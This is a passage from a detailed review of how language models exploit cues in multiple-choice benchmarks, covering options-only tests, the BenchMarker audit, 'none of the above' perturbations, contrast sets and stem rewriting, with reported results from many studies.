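Traces relied on the first four strategies more often than on shallow cues. On ARC, traces that used a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in the right answer compared with those that didn't. No other strategy made a statistically significant difference on ARC, and none of the strategies did on MMLU.

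In traces where a model guessed the missing question and then chose the correct answer, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When the model chose a wrong answer, the guess matched 9% and 13% of the time. These percentages cover only traces that contain a guessed question, so they do not mean that 83% of all correct answers on ARC came from inferring the question.

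The gap could also arise if a model picks an option by a shallow cue and only afterwards makes up a question to justify it. A question made up to fit the key will often resemble the real one, since the key answers both, while one made up to fit a distractor will be about something else. This would produce figures much like the 83% and 9%. Memory could produce the gap too. Balepur and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the models had seen the items in training, although none of the guessed questions matched an original word for word.

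### Are the traces honest?

The models may have inferred the question, or they may have justified a choice they had already made. That depends on whether their written reasoning reflects how they reached their answers, which the researchers checked in three ways.

The first test compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. Most models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict, so the reasoning did not greatly alter their behaviour. In the second test, GPT-5 read the reasoning traces and predicted which option the model had chosen. It was right more than 90% of the time, but it could not tell which traces had led to correct answers.

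These two checks are inconclusive, because a model that had already picked its answer would pass both by keeping that answer and writing an argument to support it.

In a third, more demanding check, the researchers took 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly without seeing the question and altered the options. They duplicated the correct option, added a synonym of it, replaced an option with nonsense such as "banana", or made the correct option false. If a model had kept its answer without mentioning the change, its trace would have left something out. In every case the model either switched its answer or mentioned the change. But the changes were conspicuous, and a model may well mention "banana" in a list of scientific aims and still omit a subtler cue that it used. The researchers call the traces "soft evidence".

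One of their examples shows a shallow cue in a real item. Test-takers must choose the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the stem, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the correct option to a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong. This is a single item, but it shows how an editor can use a trace to find the fault.

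### Separating shortcuts from inferred questions

BenchMarker, the toolkit from the first section, turns this distinction into an automatic check. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer the item from the options alone and guess the missing question. A majority vote decides the outcome.
2. A language model acting as judge compares the guessed question with the real one.
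3. If the models found the key but guessed a different question, the tool flags the item as having a shortcut.

Balepur and colleagues ran it on up to 1,000 items from each of twelve benchmarks. The second step made a large difference on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. The models solved 83% of its items from the options alone, but the tool flagged only 6%, probably because the options tend to be full sentences that make the question easy to guess. One example is an option stating that watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system. The tool flagged larger shares of other benchmarks, such as 12% of MMLU and 31% of HellaSwag.

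Some items were probably flagged because of lucky guesses. If three programs each guessed at random among four options, at least two would be right about 16% of the time. This figure does not apply directly to real models, which do not guess independently and solve many items by inference. Still, a rate of 12% is not clear proof that 12% of items contain a cue.

To check the judge against people, an annotator compared GPT-5's guessed question with the real stem on 271 items, both flagged and unflagged, and decided whether they tested the same thing. GPT-5 as judge agreed with the annotator on 82% of the items, while always answering "no shortcut" would have given 64%. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. Two annotators agreed with each other on 84% of a smaller sample, so the judge agreed with the annotator nearly as often as a second person did. This validates the judge's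 comparison of questions, but it does not show that the models found the key by a cue when the questions differ, or by legitimate inference when they match.

BenchMarker tested ten models on whole questions and found that they did no better on flagged items than on unflagged ones, although they should if shortcuts inflate scores. With all items pooled, average accuracy was 77% on both groups. Averaged benchmark by benchmark, it was 73% on flagged items and 77% on the others. On TruthfulQA, it was 60% on flagged items and 78% on the others.

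The result depends heavily on the second step. Without it, the items that models can solve from the options are much easier than the rest, as other researchers had found. This difference could be the inflation that the correction hides. It could also arise without any shortcut, because well-known facts are easy both to answer and to recognise from a set of options. The audit doesn't show which explanation is right.

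Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of the ten models, and the score of the top model, GPT-5, went from 87.8% to 87.7%. Removing the same number of random items did not change the ranking either, so the unchanged ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### Rankings when the question is present

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is there, as Chandak and colleagues accept. The practical importance of options-only scores depends on whether it does. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with a contrast set, a collection of paired questions that have the same options but different answers. For example, both questions in a pair might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct for one and the rain for the other. A model that looks only at the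 options would choose the same answer for both questions, so it would get one of them right and score 50% overall.

Writing such pairs by hand is slow, so they extracted them from six existing benchmarks, among them ARC, OpenBookQA and QASC, with 7,611 questions in total:

1. They linked two questions if the key of each closely resembled a distractor of the other. One question might have the key "rain" and the distractor "sun", and the other the reverse.
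2. They reduced each linked pair to the two keys, which became the shared options.
3. They chose the largest possible set of pairs in which no question appeared twice.

This gave 820 questions. Three doctoral students compared 50 of them with questions whose options came from random pairings, and all three judged the extracted distractors significantly more plausible.

They then ranked twelve open models on the original questions and on the contrast set, showing the full question each time. A model that owed its high rank to the options should drop sharply on the contrast set, but none did. The two rankings agreed with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 when the models saw five solved examples and 0.91 when they saw ten. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 66 pairs among twelve models, a tau of 0.88 means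 about four pairs changed order.

The study shows whether cues in the options change how the models rank, but not how much those cues raise their scores. If all twelve models gained equally from the cues, every score would be too high and the order would stay the same. Balepur and Rudinger also found that the models ranked highest on the original questions tended to do better on the options-only test, so rank alone makes it hard to separate skill at answering the questions from skill at using cues in the options. The contrast set has only two options per question, while the original questions have up to eight, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

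SuperGPQA is the benchmark with the most evidence that cues in the options raise scores on complete questions. In the 2025 study, when GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered directly, they did about as well on SuperGPQA without the stem as with it, but much worse without it on ARC and MMLU. SuperGPQA was also the only one of BenchMarker's twelve benchmarks where flagged items were clearly easier than the others, at 53% against 47%. When the three models reasoned before answering, they scored noticeably higher on complete questions than on the options alone, so at least part of the weakness came from having them answer without reasoning.

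## Do scores hold when the familiar answer or wording is changed?

An options-only test shows that a model can use cues in the options, but not that it does so when it is also given the question. Perturbation tests examine this more directly because they use complete items. The tester changes an item's surface features but not the knowledge it requires, then compares scores on the two versions. If the score drops, the tester infers that the model had relied on whatever changed.

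Suppose "None of the other answers" replaces the correct answer in the osmosis question. A student who knows that water leaves the cell can reject the three wrong answers and choose the new correct one. The word-matching program picks "The cell divides", the only remaining option that shares a word with the question.

A lower score on the changed version can be attributed to shortcuts only if that version is no harder for someone who understands the subject. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They argue that replacing the correct option leaves the clinical reasoning unchanged, so a model that reasons should score the same. If the change makes an item harder for everyone, part of the drop is not due to shortcuts.

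Researchers have tried several changes. The table applies them to a question about the capital of France, which Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, use to illustrate the last four:

| Change | New version | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Berlin; Madrid; Paris; Rome | Paris |
| Replace the key | Berlin; Madrid; None of the other answers; Rome | None of the other answers |
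| Replace a random option (here a distractor) | Berlin; Paris; Rome; None of the above | Paris |
| Replace a random option (here the key) | Berlin; Madrid; Rome; None of the above | None of the above |
| Lengthen the key | "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine" | Paris |
| Lengthen a distractor | "Berlin, known for its vibrant culture and historical landmarks" | Paris |
| Change the question type | Is the answer Paris? Is the answer Berlin? | True, then false |
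| Swap an irrelevant noun | "John lives in France" becomes "Mike lives in France" | Paris |

### Replacing the right answer with "none"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct answer in every question. They tested 16 models on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a private set of Spanish university-entrance exams. They report that models lost on average 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private set. The average score fell from about 66% to 30% on MMLU and from 69% to 36% on the English version of the private set.

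| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, key replaced | Relative loss | Private set, original | Private set, key replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% | 60% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% | 87% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 62% | 75% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% | 72% | 14% |

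Relative losses can make weak models look robust. Llama 2 7B ranks third for robustness on MMLU because it lost only 27.5% of its score, but that score was already low and fell from 40% to 29%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, while random guessing would give about 25%, so it must have been avoiding the "none" option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from exam questions that this option is seldom correct. That habit relies on a surface cue but is not keyword matching.

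*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) is a milder version of the test. It replaces one randomly chosen option in each item with "None of the above", placed last, so the correct answer is removed from only about a quarter of four-option items. Eighteen open models lost 12.1 points on average, with losses ranging from 7.2 to 19.7.

These two results probably reflect much the same effect, though they look very different. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU. The average score was 73.8% on the original items, 35.0% when "none" replaced the correct answer and 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one. Replacing a random option on four-option items should therefore lower the average score by about ¼ × 38.8 + ¾ × 6.4 = 14.5 points. Elhady and colleagues left about 20% of MMLU items unchanged, which would reduce the expected drop to about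 12 points. The models and benchmarks differ, so this is only a rough check.

### Is a "none" item simply harder?

Educators have argued for decades about using "none of the above" as an answer option. Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students’ Confidence?*, reports that most assessment researchers advise against it. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists it among the flaws that can make a question harder than its writer intended. But Little cites a study of 20 college tests in which questions with this option were only slightly harder than others and separated strong students from weak ones about equally well.

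Students lose marks when "none" is correct. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and others in which the average score fell from 61% to 42%. Little describes another in which students avoided "none" even on questions they could have answered without any options. The students' 19-point drop is about half the 39-point drop that Tam and colleagues found for models. The two groups took different tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a sizeable part of the models' drop comes from added difficulty. When "none" is a distractor, it lowers scores little for either group. Little found no significant difference in students' scores in four experiments.

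Some of the new keys are also wrong. One MMLU item asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The original answer is "a fetus", and the distractors include "an embryo". With "a fetus" removed, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable best answer, but a model that chooses it is marked wrong. For this reason, *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns against "none of the above" when the options are a matter of judgement.

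Many questions have a second-best answer, which can make the key wrong when "none of the above" replaces the correct option. Elhady and colleagues left 20% of MMLU unchanged for this reason. Bedi and colleagues kept 68 of 100 medical questions after a clinician checked the new versions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed only items that already had an option such as "none of the above", so their MMLU set probably contains many faulty keys. Still, faulty keys can't explain most of the drop in scores, because Tam and colleagues screened out unsuitable items and still found a loss of 39 points. Their screening was imperfect, since GPT-4o did most of it and agreed with people on only 72% of a sample of 200 questions.

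Reluctance to choose "none" seems to matter more. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on items with "none" options and measured its scores again:

| MMLU items | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| "None" is correct | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| "None" is a distractor | 64.1% | 54.7% |

The model's score on ordinary items hardly changed, so it probably hadn't learned much more about the subjects. It had become more likely to choose "none", even when another option was correct. Scores also depended on how that option was worded. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 32% when the correct option was "None of the above" and 13% when it was "Answer not found".

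Models can also fail because they choose the best option available without judging whether it is right. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, then turned each option into a true-or-false question. On MMLU, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct options but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97% and 42%. A model like this has some knowledge of the subject but not enough to rule out every distractor, so it would do well on the original question and badly if the correct option were removed.

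Scores therefore depend on the distractors. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports tests in which "none of the above" was the only correct choice. The models chose it in 93% to 100% of lists of random wrong options. With the original distractors, they chose it in 79% to 88% of lists from HotpotQA, a question set that requires combining facts, and in only 7% to 37% of lists from ECtHR, a legal dataset. The models struggled to choose "none" when the wrong options were plausible, but they had no general aversion to it.

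### Questions with no right answer at all

A model can also fail such a test by following instructions. In *When All Options Are Wrong*, Góral and Wiśnios (2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and no "none" option. They counted a response as correct if the model said that no option was right, gave the true sum or declined to answer. GPT-4o did this on 7% of the sums, although it got 82% right when the true answer was among the options. The largest Llama 3.1 model did so on 55%.

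Fifty volunteers took a quiz with three such items hidden among 27 ordinary sums, and they spotted about two of the three on average. Fourteen reportedly spotted none. Every volunteer got at least 24 of the ordinary sums right, so missing the hidden items doesn't show that a volunteer couldn't add.

The mathematics model Qwen-Math-7B handled 96.5% of the faulty sums correctly in its basic form, but only 8% after its developers trained it to follow instructions. A test like this may therefore measure how readily a model departs from its instructions, even when it clearly has the knowledge.

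### Longer options, true-or-false questions and new names

Zhao and colleagues changed the form of the questions but not the right answer. They had GPT-4o make options longer without hinting at the answer, then checked 100 by hand and found a problem in one. In the true-or-false test, a model scored only if it accepted the correct option and rejected one wrong option, so guessing gives 25%, the same as with four options. They swapped nouns in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems without options, because some MMLU questions contain no irrelevant nouns. All scores are percentages.

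| Model | MMLU, original | Longer key | Longer distractor | MMLU, multiple choice → true-or-false | GSM8K, original → new nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 | 58.8 → 30.3 | 62.5 → 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7 | 90.1 | 55.6 | 72.4 → 54.7 | 83.5 → 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 | 84.0 → 69.1 | 92.3 → 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 85.6 | 53.6 | 64.6 → 40.6 | 54.7 → 51.7 |
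| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | 93.6 | 70.6 | 78.4 → 63.5 | 80.8 → 74.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.5 | 87.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 → 54.5 | 71.3 → 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 84.7 → 59.5 | 86.7 → 79.5 |

Of all these tests, the length results give the best evidence that models use a surface cue. Every model scored higher when only the key was longer, which added difficulty can't explain. GPT-4o, which had the answers, may have made some keys more precise as well as longer, but that would not explain why a longer distractor lowered every model's score. The effect is smaller in stronger models. A longer distractor lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's score by 24 points and GPT-4o's by two. On ARC's Challenge questions, GPT-4o's score moved by at most one point in either direction.

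The true-or-false results, in which GPT-4o lost 25 points, are harder to interpret because judging "Berlin" on its own is a different task from choosing between Berlin and Paris. Wang and colleagues found that a model with partial knowledge can often make the comparison without being sure about either statement.

Replacing nouns lowered the models' scores by 3 to 10 points. Replacements further from the original in meaning lowered scores more, and may also have made some problems stranger to read. *MemoReason* (2026) tested nine models on questions about documents whose real names had been replaced with invented ones. When the correct answer stayed the same, the new names had a fairly small effect, changing scores by between −6.0 and +1.5 points. When the answer changed with the names, all nine models did significantly worse.

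### Do reasoning models lose less?

Zhao and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering. The scores of these models fall least in the "none" tests. In *None of the Others*, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini have the smallest relative losses. They also did best in the medical test, although all models there reasoned step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79% and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. These figures are imprecise because the medical test had only 68 questions. In WiCkeD, two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output lost about 2 points each when they reasoned, compared with an average of 5 for the open models.

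The size of the drop depends on the subject as well as on reasoning. Tam and colleagues found a drop of 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer first and then notice that it is missing. On the private exam set, o3-mini showed the same pattern when "none" replaced the correct answer. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score stayed at 0.98 in mathematics but fell from 0.65 to 0.05 in literature and from 0.85 to 0.26 in psychology. The model may have lacked a firm answer in those subjects, or the remaining options may have been partly right.

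In 2026, newer models still made these mistakes. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the key from mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. They offered four points for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. To separate this ability from ignorance, they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test. These models still chose a wrong option in the following share of cases:

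| Model | Chose a wrong option |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 45.5% |

Changing the penalty made little difference, but dropping the instruction and mentioning only the scoring raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate from 9.1% to 31.2%. On a mixed set of 340 MMLU questions, GPT-5 Mini chose a wrong option 42.2% of the time, even with the instruction. This again fits the idea that a missing answer is easiest to notice in mathematics.

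### Which shortcut does a drop reveal?

Replacing the key removes, all at once, the words it shares with the stem, the wording a model may have memorised and the option that looked best by comparison. Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute the resulting drop in scores mainly to memorisation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses that term more narrowly, for reproducing, almost word for word, text a model has seen, and warns against treating every correct recall as memorisation.

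Their private exam set partly tests their explanation. Models are unlikely to have memorised its unpublished questions, yet the average loss there was 50%, against 57% on MMLU. Memorisation may explain some of the difference between the two sets, but it can't explain most of the loss. The researchers also expected smaller losses on translated questions, which models are less likely to have seen. The losses were slightly larger on the translations of both sets (58% against 57% for MMLU, and 50.2% against 49.8% for the private set), yet the paper counts these results as signs of contamination. The differences are too small to be evidence for or against it.

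Testers can avoid a "none" option by slightly rewriting the stem so that a neighbouring option becomes correct, a method described in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026). In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues combined several questions about the same passage and had the model match each question with its answer from a single list of all their options. Every option was now plausible for some question, so ruling out a few obviously wrong ones helped less. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%.

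Lower odds of guessing correctly explain only part of the drop. If Qwen2.5-7B had known some answers and guessed the rest at random, its score would have fallen by about 8 points, not 24, when the number of options rose from 4 to 20. The longer prompt did not cause the drop either, since every text model did at least as well as on the original test when the researchers filled the list with unrelated wrong options. Weaker models had apparently been getting questions right by elimination, which may involve partial knowledge as well as surface cues.

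None of these tests varies keyword overlap alone. The length test isolates a cue in the options, and the "none" tests remove the right answer along with its overlap. To measure keyword matching, a tester would have to keep the right answer among the options and weaken only its link to the words of the stem, for example by replacing a technical term with its definition.

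## Does describing a concept instead of naming it prevent matching?

Describing a concept instead of naming it removes words that the stem shares with the correct option, so it defeats a program that counts shared words. It probably works much less well against a language model, which can also match meanings. Several recent benchmarks require questions to be written this way, but their builders did not test how this affects scores. The studies that compare named and described questions also changed other things.

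### Rewriting a stem

A conceptual clue is a description of a concept, or a situation in which it applies, that replaces the concept's name in the stem. Writing one takes four steps:

1. Name the concept that the question tests. In the osmosis item it is the movement of water out of a cell into a more concentrated solution.
2. List the words that give it away. These are the concept's name, its technical terms and any other word that the stem shares with the correct option. Here they are "osmosis", "hypertonic", "cell" and "solution".
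3. Replace those words with a description or a situation.
4. Give the new version to an expert who hasn't seen the key, and keep it only if the expert reaches one answer.

The easiest way to avoid naming a concept is to define it, but the definition often keeps some of the listed words. For example, "What happens to a cell in a solution with more dissolved material than the cell contains?" avoids "osmosis" and "hypertonic" but still shares "cell" and "solution" with the key. An everyday situation can avoid all four words, as in "Sliced cucumber is salted and left for an hour. Why does a puddle form?" The table shows the number of content words that each stem shares with the old options.

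| Option | Original stem | Stem with a definition | Cucumber stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osmosis moves water out of the cell into the hypertonic solution (key) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The cell divides | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chlorophyll turns red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing is produced | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the cucumber stem, all four options tie and the word-counting program has to pick one at random. Someone who understands the item would reason that the salt dissolves in the moisture on the slices and makes the liquid outside the cells more concentrated than the liquid inside, so water flows out of them.

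But a test-taker can answer correctly without that reasoning. The key is the only option that mentions water. "Nothing is produced" contradicts the puddle, and neither a dividing cell nor red chlorophyll would cause one. The key is also still much longer than the distractors.

The expert check in step 4 matters because a description can fit more than one answer. Slicing a cucumber breaks some cells open, so part of the puddle is leaked juice. The old options don't include this explanation, but if a writer added it as a distractor, a botanist could defend it as an answer.

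Rewriting can also change what a question tests. Moore and Diana describe a pilot study in which software and GPT-4o revised 20 macroeconomics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revised questions free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses similar rules for another purpose. In one experiment, a model had to describe one option of a question. The description had to fit that option and none of the other three, share no content word with it, sound natural, and make sense from the question and options alone. In one example, "the green organelle in plant cells" stands for an option about chloroplasts. The researchers ranked the first requirement, which corresponds to step 4, as the most important.

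### Rules in recent benchmarks

The simplest way to make question writers describe a concept instead of naming it is to give them a list of banned words. In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) turned professional guidelines for teaching, diet and caregiving into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o mini wrote short scenarios in which somebody departs from a recommended practice, and the basic question asks which practice. The scenario must never name the practice, so it may mention grading "delayed for weeks" but not "no timely feedback".

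Software then rejected drafts that contained the practice's own terminology or banned phrases such as "failed to", "ignored the guideline" and "difficulty with". Three experts reviewed a random sample of 150 scenarios and found 96% acceptable. Most of the rest gave away the answer more subtly, with phrases such as "aren't sufficient". Six of the 42 teaching practices never produced a scenario that passed the automatic filters, which also checked length and duplication, so strict filters can narrow what a benchmark covers.

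Chen and colleagues did not compare scores with and without the lists, but they did vary the options while keeping each scenario and its correct practice fixed. One version asks which practice would help next time and words the options as future actions. Another asks which practice fits best and gives the pros and cons of each. On the teaching questions, six of the eight models scored 48–62% on the first version and 85–91% on the second. Longer options may have given the models more text to match with the scenario, although the diet questions did not show the same pattern. Even when the stem does not name the practice, the options can still affect the score a lot.

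The Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, rules go beyond banned words. Their benchmark tests whether models know the facts about Kiswahili and English that primary-school teachers need. The prompt for the model that writes the questions contains eleven "anti-gaming" rules, and three of them bear directly on matching:

- The stem must not contain the answer in any form. "In *atakaa*, which marker shows the future?" breaks this rule because the marker, *-ta-*, is visible in the word.
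- Writers should choose cases in which matching by appearance fails. Kiswahili adjectives often repeat the prefix of their noun, as in *kitabu kizuri* ("a good book"), so a solver can get many of them right by making the words rhyme. The rule favours irregular forms and nouns whose prefixes differ from those of the words that agree with them.
- A hint should describe what the target does and not what it looks like. If the stem mentions that a word has a doubled vowel in each half, a solver can find the word by its shape.

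A second model checks every question against a longer version of the list, and human experts review what is left. One expert dropped 12 of 150 Kiswahili questions, mostly because they duplicated others, but some because the stem gave away the answer. Lelièvre and colleagues tested how their selection of questions affected model rankings, but not how the rules affected scores. All ten models in a panel correctly answered the same 217 of the 377 English candidate questions. Many of these questions may test widely known facts, so the result doesn't mean the rules failed.

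### KLEAR's shortcut check

In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) rewrote Korean exam questions so that the same knowledge took more work to apply. One source question asks who decides custody when divorcing parents cannot agree, so it states the condition under which the rule applies. A harder kind of question leaves the rule unstated, such as one that asks how someone with large savings can protect all of the money. The solver has to know that deposit insurance has a limit at each institution and work out that the money should be split between several. This change is much like replacing a concept's name with a description.

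GPT-5.5 wrote 1,964 candidate questions and audited them against eleven criteria. One criterion is shortcut resistance, which a question meets only if nobody can identify the right answer without applying the knowledge as intended. To check this, the auditor had to give the easiest way to rule out each distractor. A question could fail several criteria, and shortcut resistance was the most common failure, at 33.5% of candidates. In addition, 27.5% failed because they stated or paraphrased the rule they were testing, and 6.6% failed because a solver could match an option to a stated fact. When GPT-5.5 revised the rejected questions, it fixed 64% of the shortcut failures, the lowest share for any criterion, and introduced 209 new ones, the most for any criterion. Writing a question without shortcuts is evidently hard for a model, even when it has a diagnosis of the fault.

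Kim and colleagues do not report scores with and without the shortcut check. Their counts allow a rough estimate of the effect of all eleven criteria together, because they also gave each candidate question to GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, and rejected the ones it answered correctly. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano was right before any revision.

| How GPT-5.5 changed the question | Correct on candidates that met all criteria | Correct on the other candidates |
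|---|---|---|
| Stated rule → unstated rule | 68% of 167 | 77% of 364 |
| Stated rule → choice between competing rules | 59% of 126 | 67% of 219 |
| Unstated rule → choice between competing rules | 43% of 334 | 59% of 754 |
| All candidates | 53% of 627 | 65% of 1,337 |

In all three groups, GPT-5-nano did worse on the candidates that met the criteria, by 12 points overall. This is consistent with the audit removing shortcuts, but the audit may simply have favoured harder questions, since the columns contain different questions and several criteria have nothing to do with shortcuts. In the first row, where the model had to infer the rule from a described case, this small model still got 68% of the audited questions right, compared with the 20–25% expected from guessing. It may have known the rules, or it may have found cues that the auditor missed.

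The final 287 questions are all ones that GPT-5-nano got wrong on the screening attempt, so low scores on them partly reflect how the questions were selected, as they did on ARC's Challenge set.

### Named and described versions of the same questions

Measuring the effect of describing a concept instead of naming it requires both versions of each question. *MMLU-SR* (2024) provides such pairs for MMLU. One version of the benchmark keeps the options and replaces at least one important term in most stems with an arbitrary word, followed by a definition. In one question, "Hat" replaces "enzyme assay" and is defined as any laboratory technique that measures enzyme activity in a sample. ChatGPT-4 worked out that it had to find the disease that such a test could identify, and ruled out the other options one by one.

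MMLU-SR supplies every definition needed, so a model that understands the original question should do about as well on the new one. But the definition of "Hat" still contains "enzyme", so any association between that word and the correct disease survives. A model also has to ignore the ordinary meaning of "hat", which the original question does not require. MMLU-SR's results come from 2024 models, which are far behind current ones, so its design is now more useful than its results.

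Ghosh, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *ObfusQAte*, replaced names with indirect references. They took 256 trivia questions, mostly from a public set called TriviaQA, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write three harder versions of each. In the mildest version, "Who invented the telephone?" becomes a question about "the ingenious person who gifted us with the ability to converse audibly" over long distances. Seven undergraduates checked and corrected the results. The models had to write the answer themselves, with no options to choose from. These are their scores when they reasoned step by step:

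| Model | Named | Described | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 55.9% | 29 |
| DeepSeek R1 (100 questions) | 82.2% | 58.9% | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.9% | 50.8% | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 54.3% | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.6% | 41.4% | 33 |
| o3-mini (100 questions) | 72.5% | 45.2% | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 36.7% | 25 |

The drops are large for every model, including the two built for reasoning. They show that these models found facts much less reliably when a question referred to those facts indirectly. But the questions had no answer options to match, so the results cannot show that word overlap had inflated a multiple-choice score.

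### Obscurity and length

Part of the drop in ObfusQAte probably comes from how the questions were written. Ghosh and colleagues told Gemini to make them "significantly more challenging", which goes beyond hiding a name. Some of the descriptions are also wrong. The described version of a question about Anita Loos, who wrote *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes*, falsely adds that the author is related to the creator of a popular series about a young wizard, and three of the four models shown for that example answered with another writer. In other cases the description makes the question easier. A question about Bruce Willis's real first name, which is Walter, includes the hint that part of his name "sounds similar to Walter".

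The scoring was also strict, counting an answer only if it exactly matched an accepted one, apart from differences in capitalization, punctuation and spacing. On a question whose answer was "Duck", Llama 3.1 8B got the named version right but answered the described version with "A Mandarin duck", which this method would mark wrong.

Length is another possible cause, but it doesn't explain the results on its own. The named questions average 11.6 tokens, the word fragments that models read, and the described ones average 41.9. A version with added misleading alternatives averages 62.3, and one that surrounds the question with irrelevant detail averages 116.1. With step-by-step reasoning, six of the seven models scored higher on the longest version than on the one with misleading alternatives, so the content of the extra words seems to have mattered more than their number.

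Familiar wording may also have helped the models with the original questions, because TriviaQA has been public since 2017. Ghosh and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in two small models, but on the original questions their method did about as well as chance, so it gives little evidence either way.

KLEAR has better evidence on obscurity. Kim and colleagues tested eight models on the final questions, first as written and then with three relevant facts that they had prepared without looking at the question. On the 78 questions with an unstated rule, every model except Aya Expanse 32B scored between 41% and 92% without the facts and between 83% and 100% with them. Facts prepared this way would probably not have helped so much if the questions had been badly written. The models could evidently understand the described cases and apply a rule once they had it.

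The experiment doesn't show why the models needed the facts. A model may never have learned the rule, or it may have been able to state the rule but not recognised that the case called for it. In the second situation, the description worked as intended. Asking for the rule directly, before showing the case, would help to separate the two.

### Matching by meaning

The word-counting program fails on the cucumber stem. The co-occurrence solver, the early program that chose the option most strongly associated with the words of the stem, would probably still answer correctly, because "puddle" often occurs near "water" and only the key contains "water". A language model has probably also read recipes that advise salting cucumbers to draw out the water, and some of those recipes mention osmosis. The model could answer by recalling them, so a less familiar situation would make a better test.

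Describing a chloroplast as "the green organelle in plant cells" has the same weakness. The description shares no content word with the option, but "green" and "plant" are both strongly associated with it. Leaving out a linking word did not stop matching on QASC either, where a program that searched twice recovered much of the missing connection.

Some question writers think a definition in the stem gives away the answer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, had models write fill-in-the-blank questions for English lessons. The model wrote a complete passage and blanked out one word. It then had to paraphrase the passage to remove any visible synonym or definition of that word, so that a student must work out the answer from the passage's argument. A commercial AI evaluator approved 97.8% of the final 9,074 items, which included multiple-choice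 questions. No students answered them, so the effect of removing definitions is unknown.

The advice to describe a concept instead of naming it suits questions whose options are explanations or predictions, as in the cucumber item, because the solver has to get from a situation to a mechanism. If the options are technical terms, a definition in the stem turns the item into a vocabulary test, which a model can pass by association. A writer who wants to test more than vocabulary should therefore avoid pairing a textbook definition with a list of terms.

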